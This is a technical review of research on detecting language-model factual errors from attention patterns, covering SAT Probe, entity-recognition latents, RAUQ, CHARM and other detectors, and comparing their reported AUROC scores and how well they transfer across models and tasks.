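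One experiment compared how a smaller and a larger model handled the same question. When the name contributed relatively strongly in both models, both usually answered correctly, and when it contributed weakly in both, both usually failed. When it contributed strongly only in the larger model, usually only the larger model was right. The total contributions were scaled by the largest value in the data set, so the comparison doesn't show that larger models attend more to names in absolute terms.

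The model attends more to the names of popular players and answers questions about them more accurately. Attention might therefore predict accuracy only because both depend on how often a name appears in the training text. If so, weak attention would mainly indicate that the model knows little about the subject, so it would be a better sign of enrichment failure than of extraction failure. Checking for weak attention could then miss errors the model makes despite attending strongly to a famous subject, as may happen when it answers "Chicago" for Obama.

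### SAT Probe

SAT Probe turns the pattern into a prediction. It is a logistic classifier whose input is the attention weight from the last position to the constraint, for every head in every layer:

$$\hat{P}(V_k=1)=\sigma\bigl(w^{\top}A_{C_k,T}+b\bigr)$$

Here $A_{C_k,T}$ is the list of weights, $w$ and $b$ are learned from questions the model has already answered, and $\sigma$ converts the sum into a probability. A sum of 0 gives 0.5, and a sum of 1.39 gives 0.8. The list has 1,024 entries for the 7-billion-parameter model and 5,120 for the largest. Training includes a penalty that sets many entries of $w$ to zero. The probe reads the last token of the prompt, so it predicts before the model has written any of the answer.

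For a question with several constraints, SAT Probe multiplies the probabilities:

$$\hat{P}(\text{all constraints satisfied})=\prod_{k}\hat{P}(V_k=1)$$

If the probe gives 0.8 for the Hemingway constraint and 0.5 for the date constraint, multiplying them gives the answer a predicted 0.4 chance of being right. This assumes that the two outcomes are independent. Without that assumption, the joint probability could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.5. The outcomes are probably not independent here, because an invented book title counts as failing both constraints. The dependence could make the predicted probability inaccurate without much affecting how the probe ranks answers by reliability.

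Yuksekgonul and colleagues compiled 10 data sets totaling more than 40,000 prompts. Most prompts include the start of the answer, such as "The player was born in", so that the model completes it in the expected form. For the seven sets with one constraint, the verifier checks whether the model's output begins with the expected answer. For books and Nobel laureates, it looks up the answer in Wikidata and uses GPT-3.5 to check whether the constraint matches what is listed there. For the word questions, it checks the first and last letters.

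They compared the probe with the model's confidence (the probability it gave its own answer), with popularity, and with a constant guess. Their main measure is AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one. A constant guess scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The table gives the results for the one-constraint questions. Each cell lists the results for the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter models in that order.

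| Question | Prompts | Confidence | SAT Probe | Popularity | Attention and confidence combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball player's year of birth | 13,631 | 0.82, 0.86, 0.91 | 0.81, 0.85, 0.81 | 0.74, 0.77, 0.74 | 0.82, 0.86, 0.91 |
| Football team's founding year | 8,825 | 0.81, 0.83, 0.83 | 0.79, 0.81, 0.77 | 0.74, 0.77, 0.76 | 0.83, 0.83, 0.85 |
| Film's director | 12,197 | 0.90, 0.87, 0.75 | 0.80, 0.79, 0.73 | 0.69, 0.67, 0.55 | 0.90, 0.88, 0.80 |
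| Song's performer | 2,813 | 0.93, 0.93, 0.85 | 0.88, 0.88, 0.79 | 0.74, 0.71, 0.65 | 0.93, 0.92, 0.85 |
| Person's mother tongue | 919 | 0.89, 0.80, 0.82 | 0.98, 0.96, 0.98 | not available | 0.98, 0.96, 0.97 |
| Person's citizenship | 958 | 0.51, 0.58, 0.58 | 0.71, 0.72, 0.78 | not available | 0.76, 0.76, 0.70 |
| Organisation's headquarters | 756 | 0.77, 0.77, 0.74 | 0.75, 0.70, 0.74 | not available | 0.84, 0.82, 0.77 |

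Averaged over all 21 cases, SAT Probe scores 0.81 and confidence 0.80. The probe's small lead comes from the questions about mother tongue and citizenship, both from CounterFact, where the prompts are bare sentences such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is". On the other five kinds of question, confidence averages 0.84 and the probe 0.79. Yuksekgonul and colleagues acknowledge that their exact-match rule is strict. It counts a confident, correct answer in an unexpected form as an error, which would make confidence look like a worse predictor of errors than it is.

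The near-perfect scores for mother tongue may also reflect a pattern specific to this data set. If a model does well on French speakers and badly on others, a probe can score highly by recognising which names draw attention from heads that respond to French names, without learning to detect errors in general. Yuksekgonul and colleagues don't test this.

The probe beat popularity in all 12 cases where both were available, though only by 0.01 for football teams in the largest model. This is some evidence that the probe measures more than fame. But the number of site links is a rough measure of how often a name appears in the training text, and attention weights may be a better one.

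Adding confidence to the attention weights raised the average to 0.85. The combined detector matched or beat both parts in 18 of the 21 cases. The gain was largest for headquarters and close to zero for questions about players and songs. The clearest exception is citizenship in the largest model, where the probe scored 0.78 alone and 0.70 with confidence added. That detector had 5,120 attention features and fewer than 1,000 prompts, so it may have overfitted the training set.

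AUROC doesn't show how useful the ranking would be in practice. For film directors, the smallest model was wrong 42% of the time overall, but 87% of the time in the fifth of answers that the probe ranked least reliable and 15% in the fifth it ranked most reliable. The largest model was wrong only 14% of the time overall and 34% of the time in its lowest-ranked fifth, so discarding that fifth would remove about two right answers for every wrong one. For founding years, the smallest model was right only 13% of the time, and even in its top-ranked fifth, 63% of answers were wrong.

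Yuksekgonul and colleagues also trained the probe on the norms of the contributions instead of the weights. They say that the weights work better, and on questions with two constraints the weights did better in 7 of 9 cases. But on one-constraint questions, the norms did better in 8 of 21 cases, the weights did better in 2, and the rest were ties at two decimal places. It seems to matter little for predicting errors whether the probe measures how strongly a head attends or how much it copies.

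### Two constraints, and which one failed

The next table gives the results for the questions with two constraints, in the same format.

| Question | Prompts | Confidence | SAT Probe | Attention and confidence combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book by a given author from a given period | 1,492 | 0.73, 0.83, 0.76 | 0.77, 0.82, 0.84 | 0.82, 0.87, 0.86 |
| Nobel laureate born in a given city | 1,290 | 0.65, 0.74, 0.75 | 0.66, 0.68, 0.71 | 0.78, 0.74, 0.73 |
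| Word with a given first and last letter | 1,352 | 0.59, 0.57, 0.66 | 0.63, 0.63, 0.77 | 0.69, 0.69, 0.80 |

Both detectors do worse here than on most one-constraint questions. The probe averages 0.72, confidence 0.70 and the combination 0.78.

SAT Probe scores each constraint separately, so it can also indicate which one the answer fails, while confidence gives a single number for the whole answer. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the probe's AUROC was 0.85 for a book's author and 0.82 for its date. It was lower for the Nobel questions, at 0.72 for the city of birth and 0.60 for whether the person had won the prize. In the 13-billion-parameter model, its AUROC was 0.93 for a word's first letter and 0.61 for its last.

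The published success rates for these questions can't all be right. In all nine combinations of model and question type, the reported rate for satisfying both constraints is higher than the rate for satisfying the harder one, which is impossible. For example, in one table the 7-billion-parameter model names a Nobel laureate from the right city 12% of the time, but in another it gets the city right only 6% of the time. The error may be only in how the rates were reported, but it is a reason to treat the AUROCs for these three data sets with some caution.

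### Stopping early

Yuksekgonul and colleagues also gave the probe only the attention weights up to some intermediate layer. In the two smaller models, about half the layers were enough for most data sets, with no loss in average performance. A system that stopped at that point when it expected an error would cut computing time on those questions by about 50%. In the 70-billion-parameter model, leaving out the later layers reduced accuracy slightly more.

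Jiang and colleagues found that right answers in the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama-2 mostly emerge around layer 20 of 32. If the base version is similar, a probe that stops at layer 16 makes its prediction before the answer is readable at the last position. The probe would then probably pick up how well the early layers have recognised the name, not which attribute the heads eventually extract.

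### One probe for mixed relations

The results so far come from a separate probe for each kind of question. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also trained a single probe on half of the prompts from each of the seven one-constraint sets and tested it on the other halves. With the single probe, the average AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.80 in the smallest model, from 0.82 to 0.78 in the 13-billion-parameter model, and from 0.80 to 0.74 in the largest. For songs in the largest model, it fell from 0.79 to 0.69. They report only minor changes, which is true of the smallest model, but the loss grew with model size.

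They also say that the mixed probe still does better than popularity, but in the largest model popularity scores higher for football teams (0.76 against 0.71).

Heads that are informative about one relation may be uninformative about another, in which case a single set of weights $w$ has to be a compromise between them. That would fit the evidence that some heads specialise by topic, and a larger model has more heads that could specialise. The test doesn't show whether a probe works on kinds of question it wasn't trained on, because the training data included every relation in the test. Later attention-based detectors have been tested on new kinds of question.

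### Directions that mark an entity as known

If a head attends less to an unfamiliar name, something in the name's vector must affect the head's attention to it. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a candidate for this in Gemma 2 2B and 9B and in Llama 3.1 8B.

They used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rewrite a model's internal vector as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. For each vector, the autoencoder gives every entry in the dictionary, called a latent, an activation, which is zero for nearly all of them.

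Ferrando and colleagues asked the models about the attributes of almost 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata. They called an entity known if a model got at least two attributes right and unknown if it got all of them wrong, and dropped the rest. For each latent, they calculated the share of known entities on which it was active at the name's last token and subtracted the share of unknown ones. Then they looked for latents that separated the two groups well for all four types of entity.

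They found one known-entity latent and one unknown-entity latent in every model. In Gemma 2 2B, the known-entity latent responds to "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and the unknown-entity latent responds to "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The latents that best separate known from unknown entities are in the middle layers.

Both latents make mistakes. Ferrando and colleagues tested them on 283 titles of songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown-entity latent was active on 53% of the titles in Gemma 2 2B, 55% in Gemma 2 9B and 76% in Llama 3.1 8B, and the known-entity latent on 6%, 22% and 13%. It seems unlikely that the latents simply respond to words that are hard to predict, even though an obscure name is less predictable than a famous one, because the correlation between a latent's activation and the probability of the word was at most 0.07 on general web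 text.

### Changing what the heads attend to

Ferrando and colleagues then looked at attention heads that copy attributes from the entity to the last position, including two important ones in Gemma 2 2B, L18H5 and L20H3. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, the top tokens from L18H5 include Clippers and Raptors, both teams he has played for, and those from L20H3 include NBA and basketball. Both heads attended more to known entities than to unknown ones. This matches the pattern in Llama-2, an older model from a different family.

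To test whether the latents affect this attention, they added a multiple of a latent's direction $d$ to the vector at the name's last token:

$$x^{\text{new}}=x+\alpha d$$

This is called steering, and $\alpha$ sets its strength. Steering changes the key that each later head computes from the name's vector with its matrix $W_K$. Leaving aside rescaling and any changes in the layers between, the key's match score $s$ with the query $q$ at the last position becomes

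$$s^{\text{new}}=s+\alpha\,\frac{q\cdot(d\,W_K)}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

where $d_h$ is the length of the key. Suppose a head puts 60% of its attention on the name and steering lowers the score by 1. The odds of 1.5 to 1 fall by a factor of $e\approx2.7$ to about 0.55 to 1, so the weight drops to 36%. The head then copies less from the name, even though the rest of the name's vector hasn't changed.

As expected, adding the unknown-entity direction to the vector of a known name reduced attention to that name, and adding the known-entity direction to an unknown name increased it. The effect was strongest in the heads that extract attributes. Ferrando and colleagues used 100 prompts to compare the average change over all later heads with the change from steering with each of 10 random latents. The table shows how many of the 10 comparisons were statistically significant.

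| Model | Known-entity direction raises attention | Unknown-entity direction lowers attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 | 9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 | 10 |

The exception is the unknown-entity direction in Gemma 2 9B, which had little effect. The model's second-best unknown-entity latent passed 9 of the 10 comparisons, so the effect may still exist in this model but depend on a different direction.

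These results are evidence that the vector at the name affects the attention the name receives. They suggest how the signal that SAT Probe uses could arise, although Ferrando and colleagues studied different models and didn't run the probe.

### From less attention to a wrong answer

The knockout experiments by Geva and colleagues showed that a model needs some attention to the name, but they did not show whether weak attention causes ordinary errors. A model that never learned where an obscure footballer was born may attend weakly to his name and answer wrongly, but attending more strongly would not give it the birthplace.

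In one of Ferrando and colleagues' examples, stronger attention to a name may have led to an error. They asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist, and the model declined to answer. When they steered it with the known-entity direction, it made up an answer. In the base model, the same direction increases attention to unknown names, and it may have done so here too. But they didn't report the attention weights for that answer, and steering may have caused the fabrication in another way.

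The larger steering experiments measured how often the chat models declined to answer, not how often they answered correctly. Adding the unknown-entity direction made Gemma 2 2B decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, as well as a question about a well-known player. So these experiments show that the directions can control refusal and attention, but not that lower attention turns right answers into wrong ones.

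Even the latents' control over whether the model declines to answer may depend on unnaturally strong steering. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, retested the two latents in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. When they set the unknown-entity latent to values it takes on ordinary prompts, the model declined hardly more often than before. It declined substantially more often only when they pushed the latent beyond that range. Copying the latents' values from questions about unknown entities into matched questions about known ones reproduced only a small part of the natural difference in how often the model declines.

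The model is more accurate when a question uses an entity's common name than when it uses a rare alias. Che and Li also copied the known-entity latent's value from the common-name prompt into the alias prompt, but this didn't recover the lost accuracy. This suggests that a low value of this latent isn't the main reason for the errors with aliases. The vectors may also differ in other ways, including how much information about the entity the model has added by that point.

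Che and Li didn't measure attention, so their results don't directly contradict the attention experiments. Ferrando and colleagues used a steering strength of 100 to change attention in the Gemma models, compared with 400 to 550 to change refusals. The higher range is about twice the length of the vector being steered, so a strength of 100 is roughly a third to a half of its length. It's unclear whether that falls within the latents' natural range. A test at natural values would show how much of the attention gap between known and unknown names these directions explain.

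Weak attention to the constraints may also be an effect of a wrong answer instead of its cause. Marín (2026), in *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, added a right or a wrong one-word answer to each of 300 questions about finance, medicine and transport rules, then measured attention from that word back to the parts of the question that determine the answer. In six open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, those parts received 60% to 65% of the attention after a right answer and 42% to 46% after a wrong one. The question was the same in both cases, so the added word must have caused the difference. A detector that measures attention after the answer could therefore find weak attention to the constraints even if attention played no part in the error. SAT Probe avoids this problem because it measures attention before the model has written anything.

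The most direct test of the causal claim would be to raise the attention weights on the constraint tokens in questions a model gets wrong and check whether it then answers correctly. Yuksekgonul and colleagues suggest changing attention this way as future work but did not test it. They also note that the probe misses some errors, in which the model attends to the constraint but still fails to satisfy it.

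## Do attention-based error signals carry over to other questions and models?

SAT Probe must be trained on answers already labeled right or wrong, and the version for mixed relations was trained on examples of every relation it was tested on. Anyone using it to predict errors on a new kind of question or in a new model needs to know how much of this labeling and training they would have to repeat.

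An error signal can carry over in three ways. The method may work on a new model after researchers refit it, as SAT Probe did on three sizes of Llama-2. The same kind of head may be informative across several models or kinds of question, even if each detector needs its own weights. Or a fitted detector may work unchanged on questions or a model that were not used to fit it. Only this third way would remove the need to collect new answers marked right or wrong, but most of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 is about refitting.

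### Recall from memory and faithfulness to a text

Published scores for these detectors come from two kinds of task. In a recall task, the prompt contains only a question, such as where Obama was born. In a faithfulness task, the prompt also contains a document, and an error is a statement that the document contradicts or doesn't support. A detector can catch some faithfulness errors by checking whether the model attends to the document at all, which isn't possible in a recall task. Kahardipraja and colleagues also found that partly different heads handle stored facts and supplied text, so a good score on one kind of task doesn't guarantee a good score on the other.

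A data set's name doesn't always show whether the task tests recall or faithfulness to a document. Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, is a faithfulness test in *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection* (Frasca, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2025) because the model answers from a document. TriviaQA is a recall test in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (van Dijk, 2026) because the prompt only tells the model to answer the question briefly.

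### Refitting the method on each model

Van Dijk measures how far each head's attention is from an even spread over all the tokens it can read:

$$D=\log T-H(P)$$

$T$ is the number of tokens and $H(P)$ is the entropy of the head's attention weights. A head that spreads its attention evenly over 100 tokens scores 0, and one that puts all of it on a single token scores $\log 100\approx 4.6$. Averaging the score over the answer's tokens gives one number per head, and a logistic classifier learns from these numbers which answers are right. As in SAT Probe, a training penalty sets many of the classifier's weights to zero.

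The table gives the AUROC for three instruction-tuned models, with a new classifier for each model and data set.

| Data set | Task | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Recall of trivia | 0.835 | 0.846 | 0.835 |
| TruthfulQA | Multiple choice about common misconceptions | 0.906 | 0.906 | 0.891 |
| HotpotQA | Questions about a supplied text | 0.804 | 0.796 | 0.778 |
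| GSM8K | School mathematics | 0.767 | 0.945 | 0.789 |

The method works on all three models after refitting, but some of these figures may be unreliable. TruthfulQA had only 272 questions per run. On TriviaQA, the Llama and Mistral results match to three decimal places in AUROC, accuracy, calibration error and the spread of each, so one row was probably copied from the other by mistake.

Length could also account for part of the signal. The measure contains $\log T$, so it tends to rise with text length, and longer answers were more often wrong. Answer length alone had an AUROC of 0.36 on TriviaQA. Van Dijk counts this as a weak reverse correlation, but reversing the ranking would give an AUROC of 0.64.

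Other detectors did about as well as Van Dijk's on recall. For Llama-3.2-3B on TriviaQA, a probe on the model's hidden states (its internal vectors) scored 0.850, and a method based on the mathematical spectrum of the attention maps scored 0.836. On TruthfulQA, they scored 0.823 and 0.829, well below Van Dijk's 0.906. On HotpotQA with Mistral-7B, the best of nine competing methods scored 0.71, compared with 0.78 for Van Dijk's. Van Dijk took the competitors' scores from earlier publications, so the test questions may not have been exactly the same.

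In a separate run on TriviaQA with the Llama model, the classifier scored 0.767 when it used only attention within the prompt and 0.871 when it used only the answer's tokens. Attention therefore gives some warning of errors before the model writes anything, as with SAT Probe, but the signal is stronger during the answer.

CHARM, a detector by Frasca and colleagues, uses the attention maps without first reducing them to one number per head. It treats the text as a graph in which each token is a point. It links two tokens if any head's attention from one to the other exceeds 0.05, and labels the link with the attention weights from all the heads. A graph neural network, which updates each point using the points linked to it, then scores each token or the whole answer.

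Their main attention-based baseline on supplied text is Lookback Lens, a detector from 2024. For each answer token and head, it compares the average attention per prompt token, $P$, with the average attention per earlier answer token, $R$:

$$\frac{P}{P+R}$$

If a head gives each prompt token an average weight of 0.004 and each earlier answer token 0.012, the ratio is 0.004 / (0.004 + 0.012) = 0.25. A low ratio means the head attends more to the model's own text than to the prompt. Frasca and colleagues prove that CHARM can approximate this ratio as closely as desired, so any difference between the two detectors comes from what CHARM learns beyond the ratio.

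When Llama-2-7B-chat answered questions from documents, CHARM detected unsupported tokens with an AUROC of 0.748, compared with 0.719 for Lookback Lens and 0.498 for the model's own token probabilities. On news summaries, the three scores were 0.754, 0.744 and 0.544. CHARM's gain over Lookback Lens was modest on the first task and very small on the second.

The recall test used a different model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, and questions about films. CHARM scored 0.803, a hidden-state probe 0.770 and the model's own probabilities 0.586. A simpler version that averages features over linked tokens, without a trained graph network, scored 0.786, so most of the signal could be captured without that network. The test didn't include Lookback Lens, whose ratio was designed for prompts that contain a document.

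### The "attention probe" that reads no attention

Some of the newest detectors have a misleading name. Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026), in *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, predict errors from the prompt alone, as SAT Probe does. But their "attention probe" learns its own weighting of the model's hidden states and never looks at the model's attention weights:

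$$\hat{h}=\sum_j \alpha_j h_j,\qquad \alpha_j=\frac{e^{\,q\cdot h_j}}{\sum_k e^{\,q\cdot h_k}}$$

Here $h_j$ is the model's vector at prompt token $j$ in one layer, and $q$ is a vector that the probe learns during training. A large $\alpha$ on "Obama" would mean that the model's vector at that token helps predict an error. It wouldn't mean that any head in the model had read from that token, so these results are not evidence about extraction heads, however high their AUROC is.

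The probe's training target is also new. Miftakhova and Zaytsev sample ten answers to each question and train the probe to predict the share that are wrong, so a question with seven wrong answers has a target of 0.7. Earlier probes learned from a single answer marked right or wrong.

They trained a separate probe for each combination of three data sets and five models: Llama-2-7B, Gemma-4-E2B and three Qwen models with 3, 7 and 9 billion parameters. The table shows the range of AUROC across the five models.

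| Data set | Attention probe, ten-answer target | Linear probe on averaged hidden states | Model's stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 0.692–0.857 | 0.565–0.703 | 0.511–0.578 |
| Natural Questions | 0.663–0.815 | 0.586–0.639 | 0.477–0.609 |
| HotpotQA | 0.588–0.748 | 0.566–0.596 | 0.512–0.607 |

The attention probe did better than the linear probe for every model on every data set, but its score depends heavily on the model. On HotpotQA it scored 0.748 for Qwen3.5-9B and only 0.588 for Qwen2.5-7B, so refitting a method to another model doesn't guarantee that it will work equally well, even within one model family.

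All three data sets come with source passages, so these scores measure recall only if the prompts left the passages out. The paper's discussion of long-context prompts suggests that the prompts probably included them, at least for HotpotQA.

### Whether the same heads are informative

Van Dijk compared the heads that the classifier selected in each of the three model families. No head appeared in all three, and only a few appeared in two. This is weak evidence against shared heads, because the comparison matched heads by layer and number, and nothing in training gives a head's number a meaning. Head 6 of layer 12 in a Llama model has no particular relationship to head 6 of layer 12 in a Qwen model, so the two models could have heads that do the same job under different numbers.

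The comparison within a model is more informative, because the layer and head numbers then refer to the same heads. No head was selected on all four data sets. The closest was head 2 of layer 31 in Mistral-7B, selected on TriviaQA, HotpotQA and GSM8K. In the Llama model, head 18 of layer 13 was selected on both TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, but most heads were selected on only one data set.

Even this probably understates the overlap, because when several heads carry similar information, the training penalty tends to keep one and drop the others, and which one it keeps can depend on small differences in the data. On TriviaQA with the Llama model, removing the 50 heads with the largest weights raised the AUROC slightly, from 0.858 to 0.872, and removing all the middle layers lowered it only to 0.844, so the signal seems to be spread over many heads. The middle third of the layers contained 54%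 of the selected heads in the Llama model and 46% in Mistral-7B. In Qwen3-4B, the middle and late thirds each contained 36%.

A fairer way to compare models is to define a head by what it does. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova et al., 2026) does this with a method called RAUQ, which picks the head in each layer that attends most strongly, on average, from each answer token to the token just before it. The rule needs no labeled answers and can find such a head in any transformer.

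In their main example, Llama-3.1 8B was asked what Henry VIII is holding in his portrait and answered with a falcon instead of gloves and a dagger. Head 25 in layer 29 attended fairly strongly to the preceding token throughout the answer, except at "falcon", where its attention dropped sharply. They show similar drops at "Japan", when the model said where fortune cookies come from, and at "Mozart", when Gemma-2 9B named the composer of "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star".

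RAUQ combines this attention with the probability that the model gave each token. The confidence in token $i$ is

$$c_i=\alpha\,s_i+(1-\alpha)\,a_i\,c_{i-1}$$

where $s_i$ is the token's probability, $a_i$ is the selected head's attention to the preceding token, and $\alpha$ is a fixed setting, 0.2 for base models. Suppose that a token has a probability of 0.9 and the preceding token had a confidence of 0.8. With an attention weight of 0.6, the new confidence is 0.56. If the weight drops to 0.1, the confidence falls to 0.24, although the model was just as sure of the token. RAUQ averages the negative logarithm of these values over the answer and takes the highest result from the middle third of the layers.

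RAUQ uses only the probability of an answer's first token, because there is no earlier answer token. If a model answered the Obama question with the single token "Chicago", RAUQ would be the same as the model's own confidence, with no contribution from attention.

The results on short factual answers reflect this. Vazhentsev and colleagues tested nine models, from 360 million to 70 billion parameters, on 12 data sets, and report AUROC for four of the models. The first two columns of scores below cover seven question sets, which mix recall with mathematics and questions about a supplied passage. The last two cover only TriviaQA and instead use the prediction rejection ratio, which measures how much average answer quality rises when one discards the least certain answers. The ratio is 0 for discarding at random and 1 for discarding in the best possible order.

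| Model | RAUQ, AUROC on questions | Answer's probability, AUROC on questions | RAUQ, rejection ratio on TriviaQA | Answer's probability, rejection ratio on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.724 | 0.711 | 0.522 | 0.527 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 0.705 | 0.700 | 0.608 | 0.610 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.752 | 0.746 | 0.633 | 0.649 |
| Falcon-3 10B | 0.726 | 0.721 | 0.674 | 0.674 |

On trivia, RAUQ was never better than using the probability of the answer. It had a clearer lead on translation, where its AUROC was 0.713 for Llama-3.1 8B, against 0.686 for the probability. For question answering with the largest model, Llama-3.1 70B, eight of the 14 other methods score higher than RAUQ in Vazhentsev and colleagues' table, although they say it came second.

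They also compared the heads that the rule selects on two quite different tasks, translation and a conversational question set called CoQA. In Llama-3.1 8B, the most frequently selected head was the same in 11 of the 13 layers that RAUQ uses. But a head that usually attends to the preceding token will probably do so on any text, so this overlap was likely even if a drop in the head's attention doesn't mark errors on both tasks. The selected heads' attention was also a weak signal on its own. Scoring answers with it, without the token probabilities, gave an average rejection ratio of 0.144 over the 12 data sets, compared with 0.413 for the full method.

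The examples for Llama-3.1 8B come from layers 29 and 30, outside the range of 10 to 22 that RAUQ uses. Layer 30 alone did worse than the middle layers, with an average ratio of 0.320 against 0.380 over six data sets. The examples show the pattern at its clearest and may not be typical of the heads that produce the scores.

### Moving a fitted detector without refitting

Frasca and colleagues trained detectors on answers from documents and tested them on news summaries, then did the reverse. Llama-2-7B-chat generated both sets, so only the task changed. The table compares the AUROC of these detectors with that of detectors trained and tested on the same task.

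| Detector | Summaries, trained on summaries | Summaries, trained on document answers | Document answers, trained on document answers | Document answers, trained on summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHARM | 0.754 | 0.641 | 0.748 | 0.655 |
| Lookback Lens | 0.744 | 0.686 | 0.719 | 0.620 |
| Hidden-state probe | 0.713 | 0.634 | 0.730 | 0.638 |

Every detector lost accuracy, by between 0.058 and 0.113, though all of them stayed above chance. CHARM lost the most when it moved to summaries, where the simpler Lookback Lens did better. More flexible detectors often have this problem because they can learn more patterns that are specific to their training data. Both tasks test faithfulness, so the experiment doesn't show whether a detector trained on supplied text would catch a recall error.

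Vazhentsev and colleagues ran a broader test on Llama-3.1 8B, with ten data sets that include recall, mathematics, summaries and translation. They trained each detector either on the data set it would be tested on or on the other nine. Lookback Lens had an average rejection ratio of 0.495 in the first case and 0.166 in the second. TAD, a trained detector that uses attention to estimate how much each token depends on earlier ones, fell from 0.538 to 0.220. Detectors that use hidden states also did worse in the second case, so the problem isn't specific to attention.

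On TriviaQA, TAD scored 0.632 when trained on that dataset, compared with 0.527 for the model's own probability. When trained on the other nine datasets instead, it scored 0.394, so a user without labeled trivia questions would have done better using the model's probability. The same change lowered Lookback Lens's score from 0.497 to 0.178.

RAUQ avoids this loss because it has almost nothing to fit. Its $\alpha=0.2$ was chosen on a small sample with Llama-3.1 8B and then kept for all the base models and data sets. Of these detectors, RAUQ comes closest to working unchanged on a new model, although only one number and a rule for choosing heads carried over. For instruction-tuned models, RAUQ uses $\alpha=0.9$ and replaces the token's probability with an entropy-based measure, which leaves attention with much less influence on the score.

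A detector with a learned weight for each head can't be applied directly to another model. Each weight belongs to a specific numbered head, and another model has different heads, often a different number of them. Researchers would first need a way to match heads by function.

Ogasa and Arase (2025), in *Hallucination Detection using Multi-View Attention Features*, get around this by using the attention of one model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to find unsupported tokens in the responses of six others, including GPT-4 and Llama-2-70B-chat. Llama-3-8B-Instruct processes each response together with its prompt and documents. The features measure how much attention each token receives, how evenly that attention is spread, and how widely the token itself attends. A small trained network uses these features to label each token.

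The detector had an F1 score of 56.3% on question answering, 55.3% on descriptions written from structured data, and up to 44.5% on summaries. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, fine-tuned to find the errors directly, scored 59.7%, 50.4% and 41.6%. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the reader and a newly trained network, the detector's best scores were 50.6%, 55.4% and 41.5%.

Lookback Lens had an F1 score of at most 20.5%, and 0% on summaries, although its AUROC on summaries was 0.744 in the other study. The two measures can disagree when errors are rare, and only about 3% of the tokens in these summaries were unsupported. A classifier that never gives an error a probability above 50% will label every token as supported, so its F1 score will be zero even if it ranks the unsupported tokens fairly well.

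A detector can check text from closed models such as GPT-4 by using the attention of a second model that reads the text. However, Ogasa and Arase trained and tested on text from the same six models, so they didn't show that this works on a new one. The approach also suits checking faithfulness to a document much better than checking recall. Llama-3's attention can reflect whether a sentence matches a given document, but it can't show what happened inside GPT-4 when it tried to recall a birthplace.

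The table shows the type of task in each of the five studies and how far each signal carried over. Scores are AUROC unless marked otherwise.

| Study and signal | Models | Recall from memory | Faithfulness to a supplied text | How far it carried over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vazhentsev and colleagues: attention to the preceding token, plus token probability | Nine, up to 70 billion parameters (AUROC for four) | 0.705–0.752 on mixed question sets; no gain over probability on trivia | 0.597–0.815 on summaries | One setting for all base models; mostly the same heads on two tasks in Llama-3.1 8B |
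| Van Dijk: how concentrated each head's attention is | Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B | 0.835–0.846 on trivia | 0.778–0.804 | Refitted each time; few heads shared between data sets; no test of a fitted detector on new data |
| Frasca and colleagues: graph of all attention weights | Llama-2-7B-chat (supplied text), Mistral-7B-Instruct (recall) | 0.803 on films | 0.748 and 0.754 | Refitted each time; 0.641 and 0.655 when moved between two supplied-text tasks |
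| Miftakhova and Zaytsev: learned weighting of hidden states, not the model's attention | Five, up to 9 billion parameters | No separate test | 0.588–0.857, if the prompts included the passages | Refitted for each model and data set; no test of a fitted probe on new data |
| Ogasa and Arase: a second model's attention | Llama-3-8B or Qwen2.5-7B reading six other models | Not tested | F1 of 41.5%–56.3% | Refitted for each reader; same six writers in training and testing |

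## Can these signals catch an error about a well-known subject?

These signals mostly fail to catch errors about well-known subjects, according to the one study that scored detectors separately on such errors. In LLaMA-3-8B, a detector that used attention to the subject's name had an AUROC of 0.92 when the wrong answers had little to do with the subject. When the wrong answers depended on the subject, as Chicago does for Obama, its AUROC was 0.58, close to chance. The study, by Cheang and colleagues, has also appeared under the title *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don't Know*.

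An overall score can hide this weakness. Only about 16% of LLaMA's errors depended strongly on the subject. If a single detector scored 0.58 on those errors and 0.92 on the rest, its AUROC over all errors would be

$$0.16\times 0.58+0.84\times 0.92\approx 0.87$$

and nothing in that number would reveal the problem.

### Sorting errors by their dependence on the subject

Cheang and colleagues turned Wikidata facts about people into 12,293 prompts such as "The name of the father of Joe Biden is". LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, both from 2024, completed 3,506 and 3,354 of them correctly. A program compared the name in each output with the correct one, and a larger model judged the cases the program couldn't settle.

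To measure how far an output moved when they blocked attention to the subject, they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_t P(t)\log\frac{P(t)}{M(t)}+\tfrac12\sum_t Q(t)\log\frac{Q(t)}{M(t)},\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$$

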